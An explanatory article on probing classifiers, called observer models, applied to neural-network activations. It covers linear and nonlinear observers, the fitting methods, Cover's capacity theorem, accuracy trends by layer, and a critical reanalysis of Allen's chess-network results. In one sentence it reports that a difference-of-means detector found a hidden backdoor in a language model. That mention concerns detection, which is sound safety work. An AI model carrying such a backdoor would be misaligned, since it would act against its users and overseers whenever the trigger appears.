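# Observer models: reading properties of inputs from a neural network's activations, and what the observer's complexity says about storage

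## Activations, properties and observer models

An observer model is a small statistical model fitted to the internal activity of a trained neural network to predict some property of the network's inputs. Most of the literature calls it a probe or a probing classifier. Researchers use observers to find out whether a network's inner layers carry particular information, such as each word's part of speech in a language model, or whether the white king is in check in a chess network. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) introduced the terms "observer model" and, for the network under study, "object model".

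The simplest observers compare a weighted sum of the network's activity with a cutoff, while more complex ones are themselves neural networks. Allen proposed that the complexity an observer needs is a clue to how the object model stores the property. On this view, a weighted sum can only succeed if the network represents the property directly, and a property that only a more complex observer can recover must be represented less directly. The reasoning is natural, but it relies on words such as "stored" and "distributed", each of which can refer to several different claims.

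### Recording a frozen network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units (also called neurons), and each unit outputs one number. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the final layer's output match the labels in a set of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same numbers at a given layer. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is called an activation vector. A layer of 128 units produces a vector of 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 128-dimensional space.

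Allen's object model is a small network with three layers of 128 units. Allen trained it on 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece a human expert would move next, then ran a separate set of 211,196 boards through it and saved every unit's output. The result is a table with one row per board and 384 columns, one for each unit. Allen compares these outputs to fMRI scans of a brain.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, has a separate vector for each position in the text at each layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations are usually recorded from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Someone who wants a single vector for a whole text has to pick a position, such as the last.

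Researchers freeze the object model because, if the observer's errors could change its weights, the object model would be trained to encode the property that the observer is only supposed to detect. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) therefore prevented their probes' errors from changing the network, and suggested thinking of the probes as thermometers placed at many points in it.

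### Properties and denotation

Allen defines a property as its extension, the set of things that have it. This definition comes from logic and from denotational semantics, which represents the meanings of programs as mathematical objects. If $\Phi$ is the population of all possible inputs to the object model, then a property $\phi$ is a subset of $\Phi$. For example, "white is in check" is the set of boards on which white is in check.

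This definition is so permissive that even a random set of boards counts as a property, just as check does. Properties that coincide on the available data are also indistinguishable in practice. For example, if white is in check on exactly those boards of a dataset where the black queen stands on a certain square, no observer trained on that dataset can separate the two properties. The definition covers only attributes that an input has or lacks. For attributes that come in degrees, researchers label each input with a number and train the observer to predict it.

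The definition of denotation builds on this. Take a dataset $D$, an object model $M$ trained on it, and a property $\phi$ other than the label that $M$ learned to predict. Choose any set $S$ of units, which Allen calls a silhouette. Run every input $X_k$ through $M$, keep only the activations of the units in $S$, and label each recording by whether $X_k$ belongs to $\phi$. The result is a new dataset,

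$$E = \{(G(M, X_k)|_S,\ \mathbf{1}[X_k \in \phi])\},$$

where $G(M, X_k)$ stands for the recorded activations and the second entry is 1 if the input has the property and 0 otherwise. If training on $E$ yields an observer $O$ whose performance exceeds a threshold $t$, then $S$ denotes $\phi$ with threshold $t$.

Denotation comes in degrees and is easy to satisfy. One set of units can denote many properties, and many overlapping sets can denote the same property. Denotation also depends on the observer, so the same units may denote more properties if we allow richer observers or a better training procedure. The definition does not set $t$ relative to what guessing would achieve. With accuracy as the measure and a threshold of 0.9, any set of units denotes any property that fewer than one input in ten has, since an observer that always answers "no" exceeds the threshold. The definition makes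 the question precise, but the experimenter still has to choose a meaningful threshold.

The properties at issue are dataset-level, meaning that someone has labelled them across a whole dataset and that they differ from the label the object model was trained on. Despite the name, an observer predicts such a property for one input at a time. In one of Allen's examples, a lender removes applicants' gender from its data before training a model to filter loan applications. The lender still has the gender in its original records, so it can train an observer to predict gender from the model's activations. The observer takes the activation vector of one application and guesses that applicant's gender, not the proportion of women among all applicants. The dataset matters because the lender needs many labelled applications to fit the observer's weights and to measure the share of its guesses that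 are correct.

### Linear and nonlinear observers

Two units, A and B, are enough to show the difference between a linear observer and a nonlinear one. Suppose each unit outputs roughly 0 or 1. If we plot every input as a point, with A's activation on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the points cluster at the four corners of a square.

A linear observer computes $w_A a + w_B b + c$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations and $w_A$, $w_B$ and $c$ are numbers fixed in training. It outputs "yes" when the total is positive. On a plot of $a$ against $b$, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a straight line. Suppose the inputs with the property are those that activate at least one unit. Three of the four corners are then "yes", and a slanted line separates them from the corner at the origin.

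Now suppose the inputs with the property are those that activate exactly one unit. The "yes" corners are then diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the "no" corners. With neither unit active, the total is $c$, which would have to be negative. With only A active it is $w_A + c$, with only B active it is $w_B + c$, and both would have to be positive. Their sum, $w_A + w_B + 2c$, would then also be positive. Since $c$ is negative, $w_A + w_B + c$ is larger than that sum, so it would be positive too. But that is the total when both units are active, where the answer should be "no".

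A nonlinear observer can read this property with two hidden units, one computing ReLU$(a-b)$ and the other ReLU$(b-a)$. Their sum is $|a-b|$, which is near 1 when exactly one of the two observed units is active and near 0 otherwise. The two activations therefore contain the information, even though a linear observer can't read it. With 128 observed units, the linear observer's boundary is a flat surface in 128 dimensions instead of a line, but the same distinction between linear and nonlinear observers applies.

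Allen's simplest observer is an and-gate, which outputs "yes" only if every unit in the chosen set is active. Allen calls this simple denotation, and it matches what people tend to look for when they inspect units by hand. Linear denotation comes next, with a logistic regression or a similar classifier as the observer. The and-gate is not quite a special case of linear denotation, because "both units above zero" marks off a quarter of the plane of their activations, which a single straight line cannot do. Observers with hidden layers are more complex still.

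Allen also suggests a middle way, a chain of linear observers in which early observers recover simple properties and later ones work on those outputs. In the two-unit case, one linear observer could detect "at least one active", another could detect "both active", and a third could subtract the second output from the first. The whole chain is a nonlinear observer, but each intermediate step detects a property we can name.

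### From brain scans to artificial networks

The method came to artificial networks from neuroscience, according to *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021), which cites work by Cox and Savoy (2003), Kamitani and Tong (2005) and Mitchell and colleagues (2008). Earlier analyses of brain scans had typically averaged the activity of a whole region and checked whether the average went up or down. Decoding uses the pattern of activity across the region instead (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, *Decoding the Brain*, 2017). The experimenter treats each voxel (a small block of tissue that the scanner measures as one) as a dimension, trains a classifier on part of the recordings, and tests it on the rest. Haxby and colleagues used pattern analysis to tell that a person was seeing a face, even after leaving out the region that researchers had taken to be the brain's specialised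 face area.

Kamitani and Tong's experiment shows why a weighted sum can reveal information that an average hides. They wanted to tell from scans of the primary visual cortex which way a striped pattern was tilted. According to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, some voxels responded slightly more to one orientation than to others, even though each voxel in that area contains something like 40,000 neurons. With that many neurons, one would expect a voxel to include some for every orientation and to respond equally to all of them. A single voxel's bias was not necessarily informative, but a linear classifier that combined many voxels recovered the tilt.

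Neuroscientists often prefer linear decoders on principle. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, a study of how the visual cortex of untrained monkeys responds to written words, uses linear decoders as simple models of what a downstream neuron could do. The decoder's weights represent synaptic strengths, and its decision boundary represents the neuron's firing threshold.

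Researchers began applying the approach to artificial networks around 2015 and 2016, when several groups trained classifiers on the activations of language and vision models. Alain and Bengio, one of these groups, mostly predicted the image classes that the network was trained to predict, but noted that any other set of labels could be used. Allen's 2021 paper cites none of this probing work. Its distinctive contributions are the formal definition and the emphasis on what the observer's complexity indicates about storage.

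### Present, linearly readable, or used

Saying that a network stores a property can mean that the information is present in the activations, that it is linearly readable, or that the network uses it. Some of these can be true of a layer while others are false.

Information is present if some function of the activations, however complicated, predicts the property better than one could without them. This is a weak condition. Alain and Bengio illustrate it with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information as the photograph, but nobody reading it would notice the lion in time to run. The formal version is the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

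$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the property, $Y$ one layer's activations and $Z$ the next layer's. Then no layer can contain more information about the property than the layer before it, and the raw input contains at least as much as any of them. Neuroscientists call the resulting trap "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova and colleagues note. A powerful enough classifier could in principle recognise objects from the activity of the retina, and it would not follow that the retina recognises objects. Allen makes a related point about a network that plays Pac-Man: a full representation of the maze logically entails which paths are open, even if nothing in the network represents the paths as such.

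Linear readability is a stronger condition than the presence of information, and it can improve from layer to layer while the total information shrinks. It matters because a unit in a plain network begins by taking a weighted sum, so if a linear observer can read a property off a layer, a single unit in the next layer could pick it up in one step. *Bridging Conflicting Views on Eye Position Signals* applies this reasoning to a simulated brain network, where a linear decoder recovers eye position, showing that the information is accessible as well as present. It is less safe to conclude that a property is inaccessible because a linear observer fails to read it. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most steps from layer to layer in language models are nonlinear, so a linear observer may understate what the rest of the network can extract. Barez and colleagues note that a low score may mean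 either that the information is absent or that the observer is too simple to recover it.

The network uses the property if changing the property's value in the activations would change the output. An observer's score cannot settle this causal question, because it measures only a correlation between activations and labels. Ritchie and colleagues argue against what they call the "decoder's dictum", the idea that decodable information is strong evidence of what neural activity represents. In brain scans, for example, classifiers recover the direction of motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from the area MT+. Yet most cells in MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all.

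In the loan example, a high score for the gender observer would show that the activations carry a proxy for gender. Allen mistakenly writes that it would show the model has learned to discriminate by proxy, but the model's decisions may not depend on that proxy. To find out whether they do, the lender would have to intervene by deliberately changing the activations and observing the output.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

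When researchers call a property distributed, they may mean that many units carry it or that the network encodes it nonlinearly, which are independent conditions.

The older meaning is a code spread across many units. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues discussed concepts represented this way, and neuroscientists speak of population codes in the same sense. A spread code can be easy for a linear observer to read. Suppose half of all inputs have some property, and each of 128 units is more active for those inputs, on average, by a fifth of the unit's standard deviation. If the noise is bell-shaped, a guess from any single unit is right about 54% of the time. If the noise is also independent between units, adding up all 128 makes the signal 128 times larger but the noise only about 11 times larger, so the guess is right about 87% of the time. Kamitani and Tong's voxels are a real example of this.

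A nonlinear code need not involve many units. The "exactly one active" property involved two, and even one is enough if it outputs a middling value for inputs with the property and a low or high value for all others, because no single cutoff separates the middle from both ends. Allen imagines a more realistic case, in which a group of units in a video network detects roundness in good light and movement in the dark. A linear observer has to give those units the same weights in both conditions, so a weight that helps it find round objects in good light will make it mistake movement for roundness in the dark. A nonlinear observer can take the light level into account if the activations also encode it.

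The number of units a code involves can also depend on the choice of axes. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in a transformer's residual stream singles out the individual units, and that one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation. A property that seems to involve hundreds of units may lie along a single axis after such a rotation. The rotation doesn't change whether a linear observer can in principle read the property, because the observer's weights can be rotated along with the activations.

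## Fitting a linear observer step by step

### From recordings to a test score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations reveal that a film review is favourable. The researcher first chooses a layer and a position in the text at which to record the activations. They can also choose a place within the layer, because each transformer layer is a sequence of modules, including an attention step that brings in information from other positions and a small feedforward network. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, recorded at eight places in every layer. Researchers rarely know the best place in advance, so they usually record at many and compare the results.

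The researcher then runs every input through the object model and saves the activation vectors, because fitting an observer takes many passes over the same examples and rerunning the object model on each pass would be slow. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, an image classifier, but could read saved activations from disk at 6,000 a second. Each saved vector also needs a label from a source other than the object model, such as the star rating that came with a review.

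Next, the researcher divides the examples into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. A random division is often inadequate because related examples, such as two excerpts from one review, produce similar activation vectors. If one lands in the training set and the other in the test set, an observer can score well by memorising, so related examples should be kept in the same set. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers injected one of nine sentences into a language model's activations and fitted an observer to identify which one. In one experiment, they divided the trials into five parts, keeping all trials on the same passage together, and tested on each part after training on the other four. In another, they drew the training and test sentences from separate pools.

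The researcher now fits the weights on the training set several times, each time with a different strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), and keeps the version that does best on the validation set. The researcher evaluates only this version on the test set, then repeats the whole procedure for every layer.

A researcher who reports only the best layer should also use the validation set to choose it, since the highest of 40 test scores is probably high partly by luck. Odonnat and colleagues label some of their results "oracle" gains because they picked the best location by its test accuracy. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the fit with different random seeds and data splits.

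### Three ways to choose the weights

For a property that an input has or lacks, the usual linear observer is logistic regression. If $h_i$ is the activation vector for input $i$, the observer computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}.$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

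where $N$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is 1 if input $i$ has the property and 0 otherwise. The part in brackets, the cross-entropy, penalises the observer for giving the correct label a low probability. The last term is the regularisation: $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. With more than two classes, the observer computes one weighted sum per class, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

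This loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. Alain and Bengio saw this as an advantage over observers with hidden layers, whose scores depend partly on how well training went.

For a numeric property the standard choice is ridge regression. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the latitude of places and the release date of books among the numeric properties that researchers have found to be linear in language models. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty,

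$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w\cdot h_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

and has an exact solution. Subtract each unit's average from its activations and the average label from the labels, and stack the activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$. Then

$$w=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top y.$$

The difference-of-means method takes the least computation and needs no fitting. Its direction is the average activation vector of the inputs with the property minus the average of those without it, $w=\bar h_1-\bar h_0$. A natural cutoff is halfway between the two averages.

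These methods can give different results even with two units and six reviews. Suppose units A and B both become more active as a review gets longer, and A's activation is also 1 higher if the review is favourable. The favourable reviews produce the vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), and the unfavourable ones produce (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4).

The averages are (3, 2) for the favourable reviews and (2, 2) for the unfavourable ones, so the difference of means is (1, 0). This observer therefore uses only A, with a cutoff of 2.5. It misclassifies the short favourable review, where A is 1, and the long unfavourable one, where A is 4, but classifies the other four correctly.

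Ridge regression can also be applied here, with 1 and 0 as the labels. After subtracting the averages, the squares of A's activations add up to 17.5, the squares of B's to 16, and the products of the two to 16. The products with the labels add up to 1.5 for A and 0 for B. The formula then amounts to two equations:

$$(17.5+\lambda)w_A+16w_B=1.5,\qquad 16w_A+(16+\lambda)w_B=0.$$

Without a penalty, the second equation gives $w_B=-w_A$, and the first then gives $w_A=1$. The observer computes A minus B, which is exactly 1 for every favourable review and 0 for every other review. B alone carries no information about favourability, but it measures length, so subtracting it removes the effect of length from A.

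With a penalty, $w_B=-\frac{16}{16+\lambda}w_A$. As $\lambda$ grows, B's weight shrinks relative to A's, and the direction moves from (1, −1) towards (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means. The observer classifies all six reviews correctly when $\lambda$ is below 16/3. At $\lambda=16$ it makes the same two mistakes as the difference of means.

Logistic regression also needs the penalty because, without it, there is no best solution when the training examples are perfectly separable. With weights (1, −1) and a constant of −½, the model classifies all six reviews correctly at an average cross-entropy of 0.47. Multiplying the weights and constant by ten leaves the decisions unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy to 0.007, and larger multiples lower it further, so unpenalised weights grow for as long as training continues.

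The difference of means generally picks a poor direction when units share a source of variation unrelated to the property. Regression can cancel that variation, but it has to estimate how the units vary together, and a layer of 4,096 units has more than eight million pairs. With few examples those estimates are poor, and the difference of means may do better on new data. The choice of method matters little if the two groups are far apart. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means detector for a hidden backdoor in a language model. It worked with a small set of contrasting prompts, apparently because the backdoor's activations lay so far from the rest that many directions would have separated them.

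### How much a linear observer can memorise

A linear observer that reads thousands of units can reproduce any labels on its training set when the number of examples is limited, so its success there may not be due to the object model. People often assume that any success must be, because they consider a linear observer too weak to learn much by itself. That assumption is reasonable when the observer reads two units.

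Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the possibilities. There are $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points "yes" or "no". Suppose the points lie in $d$ dimensions and are in general position, which means that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

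Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take a labelling of $N$ points that some boundary produces, and add one more point. The new point falls on at least one side. It can go on either side if some boundary that produces the labelling passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on whichever side we like. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for $C(N,d-1)$ labellings. Hence

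$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1).$$

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule, which is where the binomial coefficients come from.

An observer's constant term lets the boundary lie away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension. We can check this on the example of two units with four corners. Two units and a constant make three dimensions, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. A linear observer cannot produce the other two, which are "exactly one unit active" and its opposite.

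If $N$ is no larger than $d$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient in its row of Pascal's triangle and equals $2^{N-1}$, so all $2^N$ labellings are possible. If $N=2d$, the sum includes exactly half of a symmetrical row, so half of all labellings are possible. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight.

A linear observer on a layer of 4,096 units has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per unit plus a constant. It can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194. The fraction it can fit drops sharply around that point, from about 98% of labellings for 8,000 examples to about 1% for 8,400.

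A perfect training score on 4,000 reviews is therefore no evidence about the object model, since the observer could have scored as well on labels assigned by coin toss. On new reviews, an observer trained on coin-toss labels would be right about half the time. Control tasks build on this idea by deliberately giving an observer arbitrary labels. Allen's chess data carry little risk of this problem, because an observer of all 384 units can fit half the possible labellings of 770 boards, and Allen recorded 211,196 boards.

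Even when there are too many examples for the observer to memorise, they may not determine its boundary. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it on one side and some on the other. For a layer of $d$ units, $N$ training examples and a labelling picked at random from the separable ones, the probability of ambiguity is $C(N,d)/C(N,d+1)$. For large layers this is close to 1 up to $N=2d$ and then falls roughly as $d/(N-d)$. With 4,096 units and ten times as many examples, about one new point in nine would still be ambiguous.

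These figures are pessimistic for real properties. Cover assumed random labels and ignored two things that help in practice: examples of the same category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap. Real activations also tend to lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than the layer has units, which reduces the number of labellings an observer can fit. The number of units is therefore a rough guide to whether the training set may be too small, and judging whether the observer learned anything general still requires a test score.

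### Repeating the fit at every depth

In 2016, Alain and Bengio established the practice of plotting an observer's score against depth. They fitted an observer after each of 16 successive blocks in ResNet-50 to predict the network's own image classes, and measured its error on validation images from ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time.

A layer in such a network outputs a grid of values for each of its channels, and the full set is too large for a convenient observer. Alain and Bengio therefore pooled each channel into a single number. The number of channels grows with depth, so later observers received longer vectors:

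| Blocks | Numbers per image | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error rose only once, by one percentage point between blocks 7 and 8. Longer vectors might explain some of the improvement between rows, but the error also fell steadily within each row, where vector length stayed the same.

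For Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, they gave each observer 1,000 randomly chosen activations after about two weeks of training. They admitted that the comparison was unfair, because 1,000 was 25% of the activations at the smallest location but less than 0.25% at the largest. The error again fell almost steadily towards the output.

Alain and Bengio found the regularity surprising, since training directly rewards linearly separable classes only at the last layer. Error can also fall with depth before any training. In a small untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the observers' error fell from 8% to 2% along the layers, mostly at the first ReLU. Random nonlinear combinations of pixels are evidently easier for a linear observer to use than the pixels themselves, so an improvement with depth does not always come from what the object model has learned.

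They also used observers to diagnose a fault in a digit classifier they had built far deeper than the task needed, with 128 layers of 128 units each. They added a connection that carried the input directly past the first half of the layers, which made the network trainable. The fault wasn't visible in the loss, but the observers showed that the first 64 layers carried no useful signal. The weights in those layers weren't zero, but the network had learned to work without them.

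Later researchers found a different pattern in language models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several families of models on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. Odonnat and colleagues fitted more than 54,000 linear observers to nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and found that the best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way through the model.

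The gain from depth alone was modest. In the residual stream, moving from the last layer to 60% depth raised accuracy in eight of the nine models, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and lowered it by 1.1 points in the smallest Llama 3 model. Recording at the same depth from the module that rescales activations before the feedforward network added 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine. Rescaling can't add information, so at least part of this gain must come from making the information easier for a linear observer to read. Odonnat and colleagues chose this location after seeing the results on the same models, so the gain may be smaller on others.

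Later layers sometimes work better than middle ones. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), accuracy on synthetic tasks rose with depth in GPT-2 and more sharply in GPT-2 medium, where it approached 90% in the final layers. In distilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2, it levelled off or fell after layers 5 and 6.

One explanation is that the last layers specialise in the object model's own training task. In Alain and Bengio's experiments, the observer had the same task, so it would naturally do well at the last layer. A language model's last layers prepare a prediction of the next word, which may make other properties harder to read. Odonnat and colleagues found support for this by fitting observers to a pretrained model before and after training it further on the observer's task. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before the further training,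 if the new data differed substantially from the original training data, but rose through to the last layer afterwards.

Skean and colleagues emphasise the type of training instead. On ImageNet, the observer's accuracy improved up to the last layer in four vision transformers that were not trained to predict the next piece of an image, but peaked in the middle layers of one that was. Training type can't fully explain where the peak falls, because Odonnat and colleagues also found intermediate peaks in transformers trained without next-piece prediction, especially on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as quick sketches.

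Lee and colleagues regard the cause of linear structure as an open problem. The mathematical arguments for it apply only to the last layer, yet experiments on sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness tend to find it most clearly in the middle layers. They propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the location in it, the property and the dataset, since changing any one of them can change the result.

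## What an observer's score has to beat

A good score on new inputs shows that an observer learned something general, but not that the object model helped. The observer might have scored as well by always guessing the most common answer, reading the raw input, or reading an untrained network. It might also have picked up only the object model's final answer. Most of the results in Allen's chess experiment disappear after the simplest of these comparisons.

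### Allen's chess experiment

Allen gave the object model each board as an 8 × 8 × 6 grid of numbers. Each of the six layers covers one type of piece, with 1 for a white piece, −1 for a black piece and 0 otherwise. If black was to move, Allen flipped the board and swapped the colours, so the player to move was always white. The network gives each of the 64 squares a probability of holding the piece that the human expert moved next. Its top choice was right for 40% of the training boards and 37% of the test boards. With all 16 of white's pieces on the board, a random choice among them would be right about 6% of the time.

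Allen then trained observers on the network's 384 activations to predict whether white has a material advantage by the standard piece values, whether white is in check, and whether white has too little material left to win (for example, only a king and a bishop). White has a material advantage on 76% of boards, is in check on 4.7%, and has too little material on 0.06%, about 127 of the 211,196 boards. The 76% figure is surprisingly high, since "white" means whichever player is about to move. Perhaps Allen counted equal material as an advantage.

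Each property had a linear, a multilayer and a convolutional observer. The linear observer was a logistic regression, and the multilayer observer had three hidden layers of 256 units. The convolutional observer treated the activations as a small picture, with one row for each of the object model's layers, and combined neighbouring values. The order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so being neighbours means nothing, and any advantage this observer had probably came from its size. If Allen connected the convolutional observer's layers in the usual way, it had over three million weights, against about 230,000 for the multilayer observer.

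| Property | Observer | Test accuracy | Test F1 | Training accuracy | Training F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | Linear | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| | Multilayer | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| | Convolutional | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| White in check | Linear | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| | Multilayer | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| | Convolutional | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
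| Too little material to win | Linear | 0.99 | 0.0014 | 0.99 | 0.0014 |
| | Multilayer | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.99 | 0.0013 |
| | Convolutional | 0.99 | 0.1310 | 1.00 | 0.0584 |

Allen reported F1 as well as accuracy to allow for the uneven base rates. If $TP$ is the number of correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the number of wrong "yes" answers and $FN$ the number of wrong "no" answers, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

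Correct "no" answers don't count toward F1, so an observer can't score high on a rare property by always answering "no". Allen concluded that even a linear observer predicts material advantage with high accuracy, that none of the observers predicts the other two properties well, and that the convolutional observer does best on all three.

### What guessing achieves

F1 has the opposite weakness, because it rewards answering "yes" when the property is common. Suppose a share $p$ of boards have the property and an observer answers "yes" to every board. Then $TP$ is $p$ of the total, $FP$ is $1-p$ and $FN$ is zero, so

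$$F_1=\frac{2p}{2p+(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The best accuracy available without looking at the board is the share of the commoner answer, which is $p$ or $1-p$. Allen reports neither figure, but both follow from the base rates by arithmetic:

| Property | Accuracy of the commoner answer | Linear observer's test accuracy | F1 of always answering "yes" | Linear observer's test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
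| Material advantage | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| White in check | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Too little material to win | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.0012 | 0.0014 |

The linear observers do barely better than guessing, if at all. Because the figures are rounded, the actual gain in accuracy for material advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to two percentage points.

Some of the F1 scores also can't come from the same predictions as the accuracies beside them. The convolutional observer has a training accuracy of 0.99 for check, so at most 1.5% of its answers were wrong after allowing for rounding. Since white is in check on 4.7% of boards, the observer must have correctly identified check on at least 3.2% of all boards. Its F1 should therefore be at least 0.81, but Allen reports 0.16. The multilayer and convolutional observers' training scores for material advantage are inconsistent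 in the same way. One possible explanation is that the F1 calculation counted nearly every board as a "yes", which would also explain why so many scores match the formula above. The accuracies are safer evidence than the F1 scores.

Allen also points out that the convolutional observer's F1 for too little material is up to two orders of magnitude higher than the others'. But a score of 0.131 still means about 13 mistakes for every positive board it correctly identified. The score is also unstable because there are so few positive boards, and it was more than twice as high on the test boards as on the training boards.

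In the table, only the multilayer and convolutional observers clearly beat guessing, and only for material advantage, where their test accuracy is 0.81. They reduce the error from 24% to 19%, which removes about a fifth of the mistakes that guessing would make, while the linear observer removes about a twenty-fifth. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about material that the linear observer didn't extract.

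Even this result depends on how Allen divided the boards, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes building both the observers' training data and their test data from the object model's test boards. If the two sets had been identical, the convolutional observer would have scored about 0.95 on the test, because it would have trained on four-fifths of the boards and got 99% of those right. Its actual score of 0.81 suggests that most of the test boards were new to it. Perhaps one of the two sets actually came from the object model's training boards.

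### Single units and material advantage

The claim that individual units denote material advantage relies on the same F1 score. The linear observer gave two units, one in the second layer and one in the third, much larger weights than the rest. Allen fitted a logistic regression to the pair and then to each unit separately. All three regressions had the same F1 as the observer of all 384 units, so Allen concluded that each of the two units denotes material advantage with threshold 0.86.

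Always answering "yes" also gives an F1 of 0.86. A unit that never activates would pass the test just as easily, because a logistic regression can answer "yes" every time using only its constant term. Allen noticed that the property that seemed to have its own units also had the most moderate base rate. A simple explanation is that the F1 of always answering "yes" rises with the base rate, and material advantage had the highest base rate of the three.

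This observation led Allen to measure how often each unit activates, which requires no observer or labels. The median unit was active on 71.6% of boards, and only three of the 384 were active on between 49% and 51%. Deeper layers had higher medians and more units that never activated. To check whether the inactive units explained the higher medians, Allen randomly silenced units in the first layer until it had as many inactive ones as the second or third. This gave medians of only 67% and 63%, so the inactive units were not the explanation. Allen suggests that a unit active on most boards is useful because the boards on which it is inactive form a small, specific group.

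Units this active also produce high F1 scores by chance. If a unit is active on a share $q$ of boards, independently of a property with base rate $p$, then treating its activity as a "yes" gives an F1 of $2pq/(p+q)$. For the median unit, with material advantage as the property, that is 0.74.

### The property may already be in the input

Beating the base rate shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the information may have been just as easy to read before the object model processed it. In Allen's encoding, material advantage is a weighted sum of the input compared with a cutoff. Let $x_{s,\text{pawn}}$ be the number on square $s$ in the pawn layer, and so on for the other pieces. With the usual piece values, white's lead in material is

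$$m=\sum_{s=1}^{64}\left(x_{s,\text{pawn}}+3x_{s,\text{knight}}+3x_{s,\text{bishop}}+5x_{s,\text{rook}}+9x_{s,\text{queen}}\right).$$

The encoding gives white's and black's pieces opposite signs, so white's count positively and black's negatively. White is ahead whenever $m$ is above zero, so a linear observer of the raw board can classify every position correctly. The comparison is also fair in size, because the board has 8 × 8 × 6 = 384 numbers, as many as the object model has units.

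An observer of the raw input can therefore reach an accuracy of 1.00, while Allen's linear observer of the activations reached 0.77. Allen took the gap between linear and nonlinear observers as a sign that the object model holds properties in a form that only complex observers can discover. But material advantage was in the simplest possible form in the input, and the object model made it harder to read.

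The other two properties aren't linear in this input. Whether a rook gives check depends on whether another piece stands in between, which no fixed set of weights can take into account. Whether white has too little material depends only on white's pieces, but a weighted sum of Allen's encoding always mixes white's pieces with black's. If a linear observer of the activations had detected either property well, some of that success might have come from the object model, but neither score beat guessing.

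### AlphaZero's chess concepts

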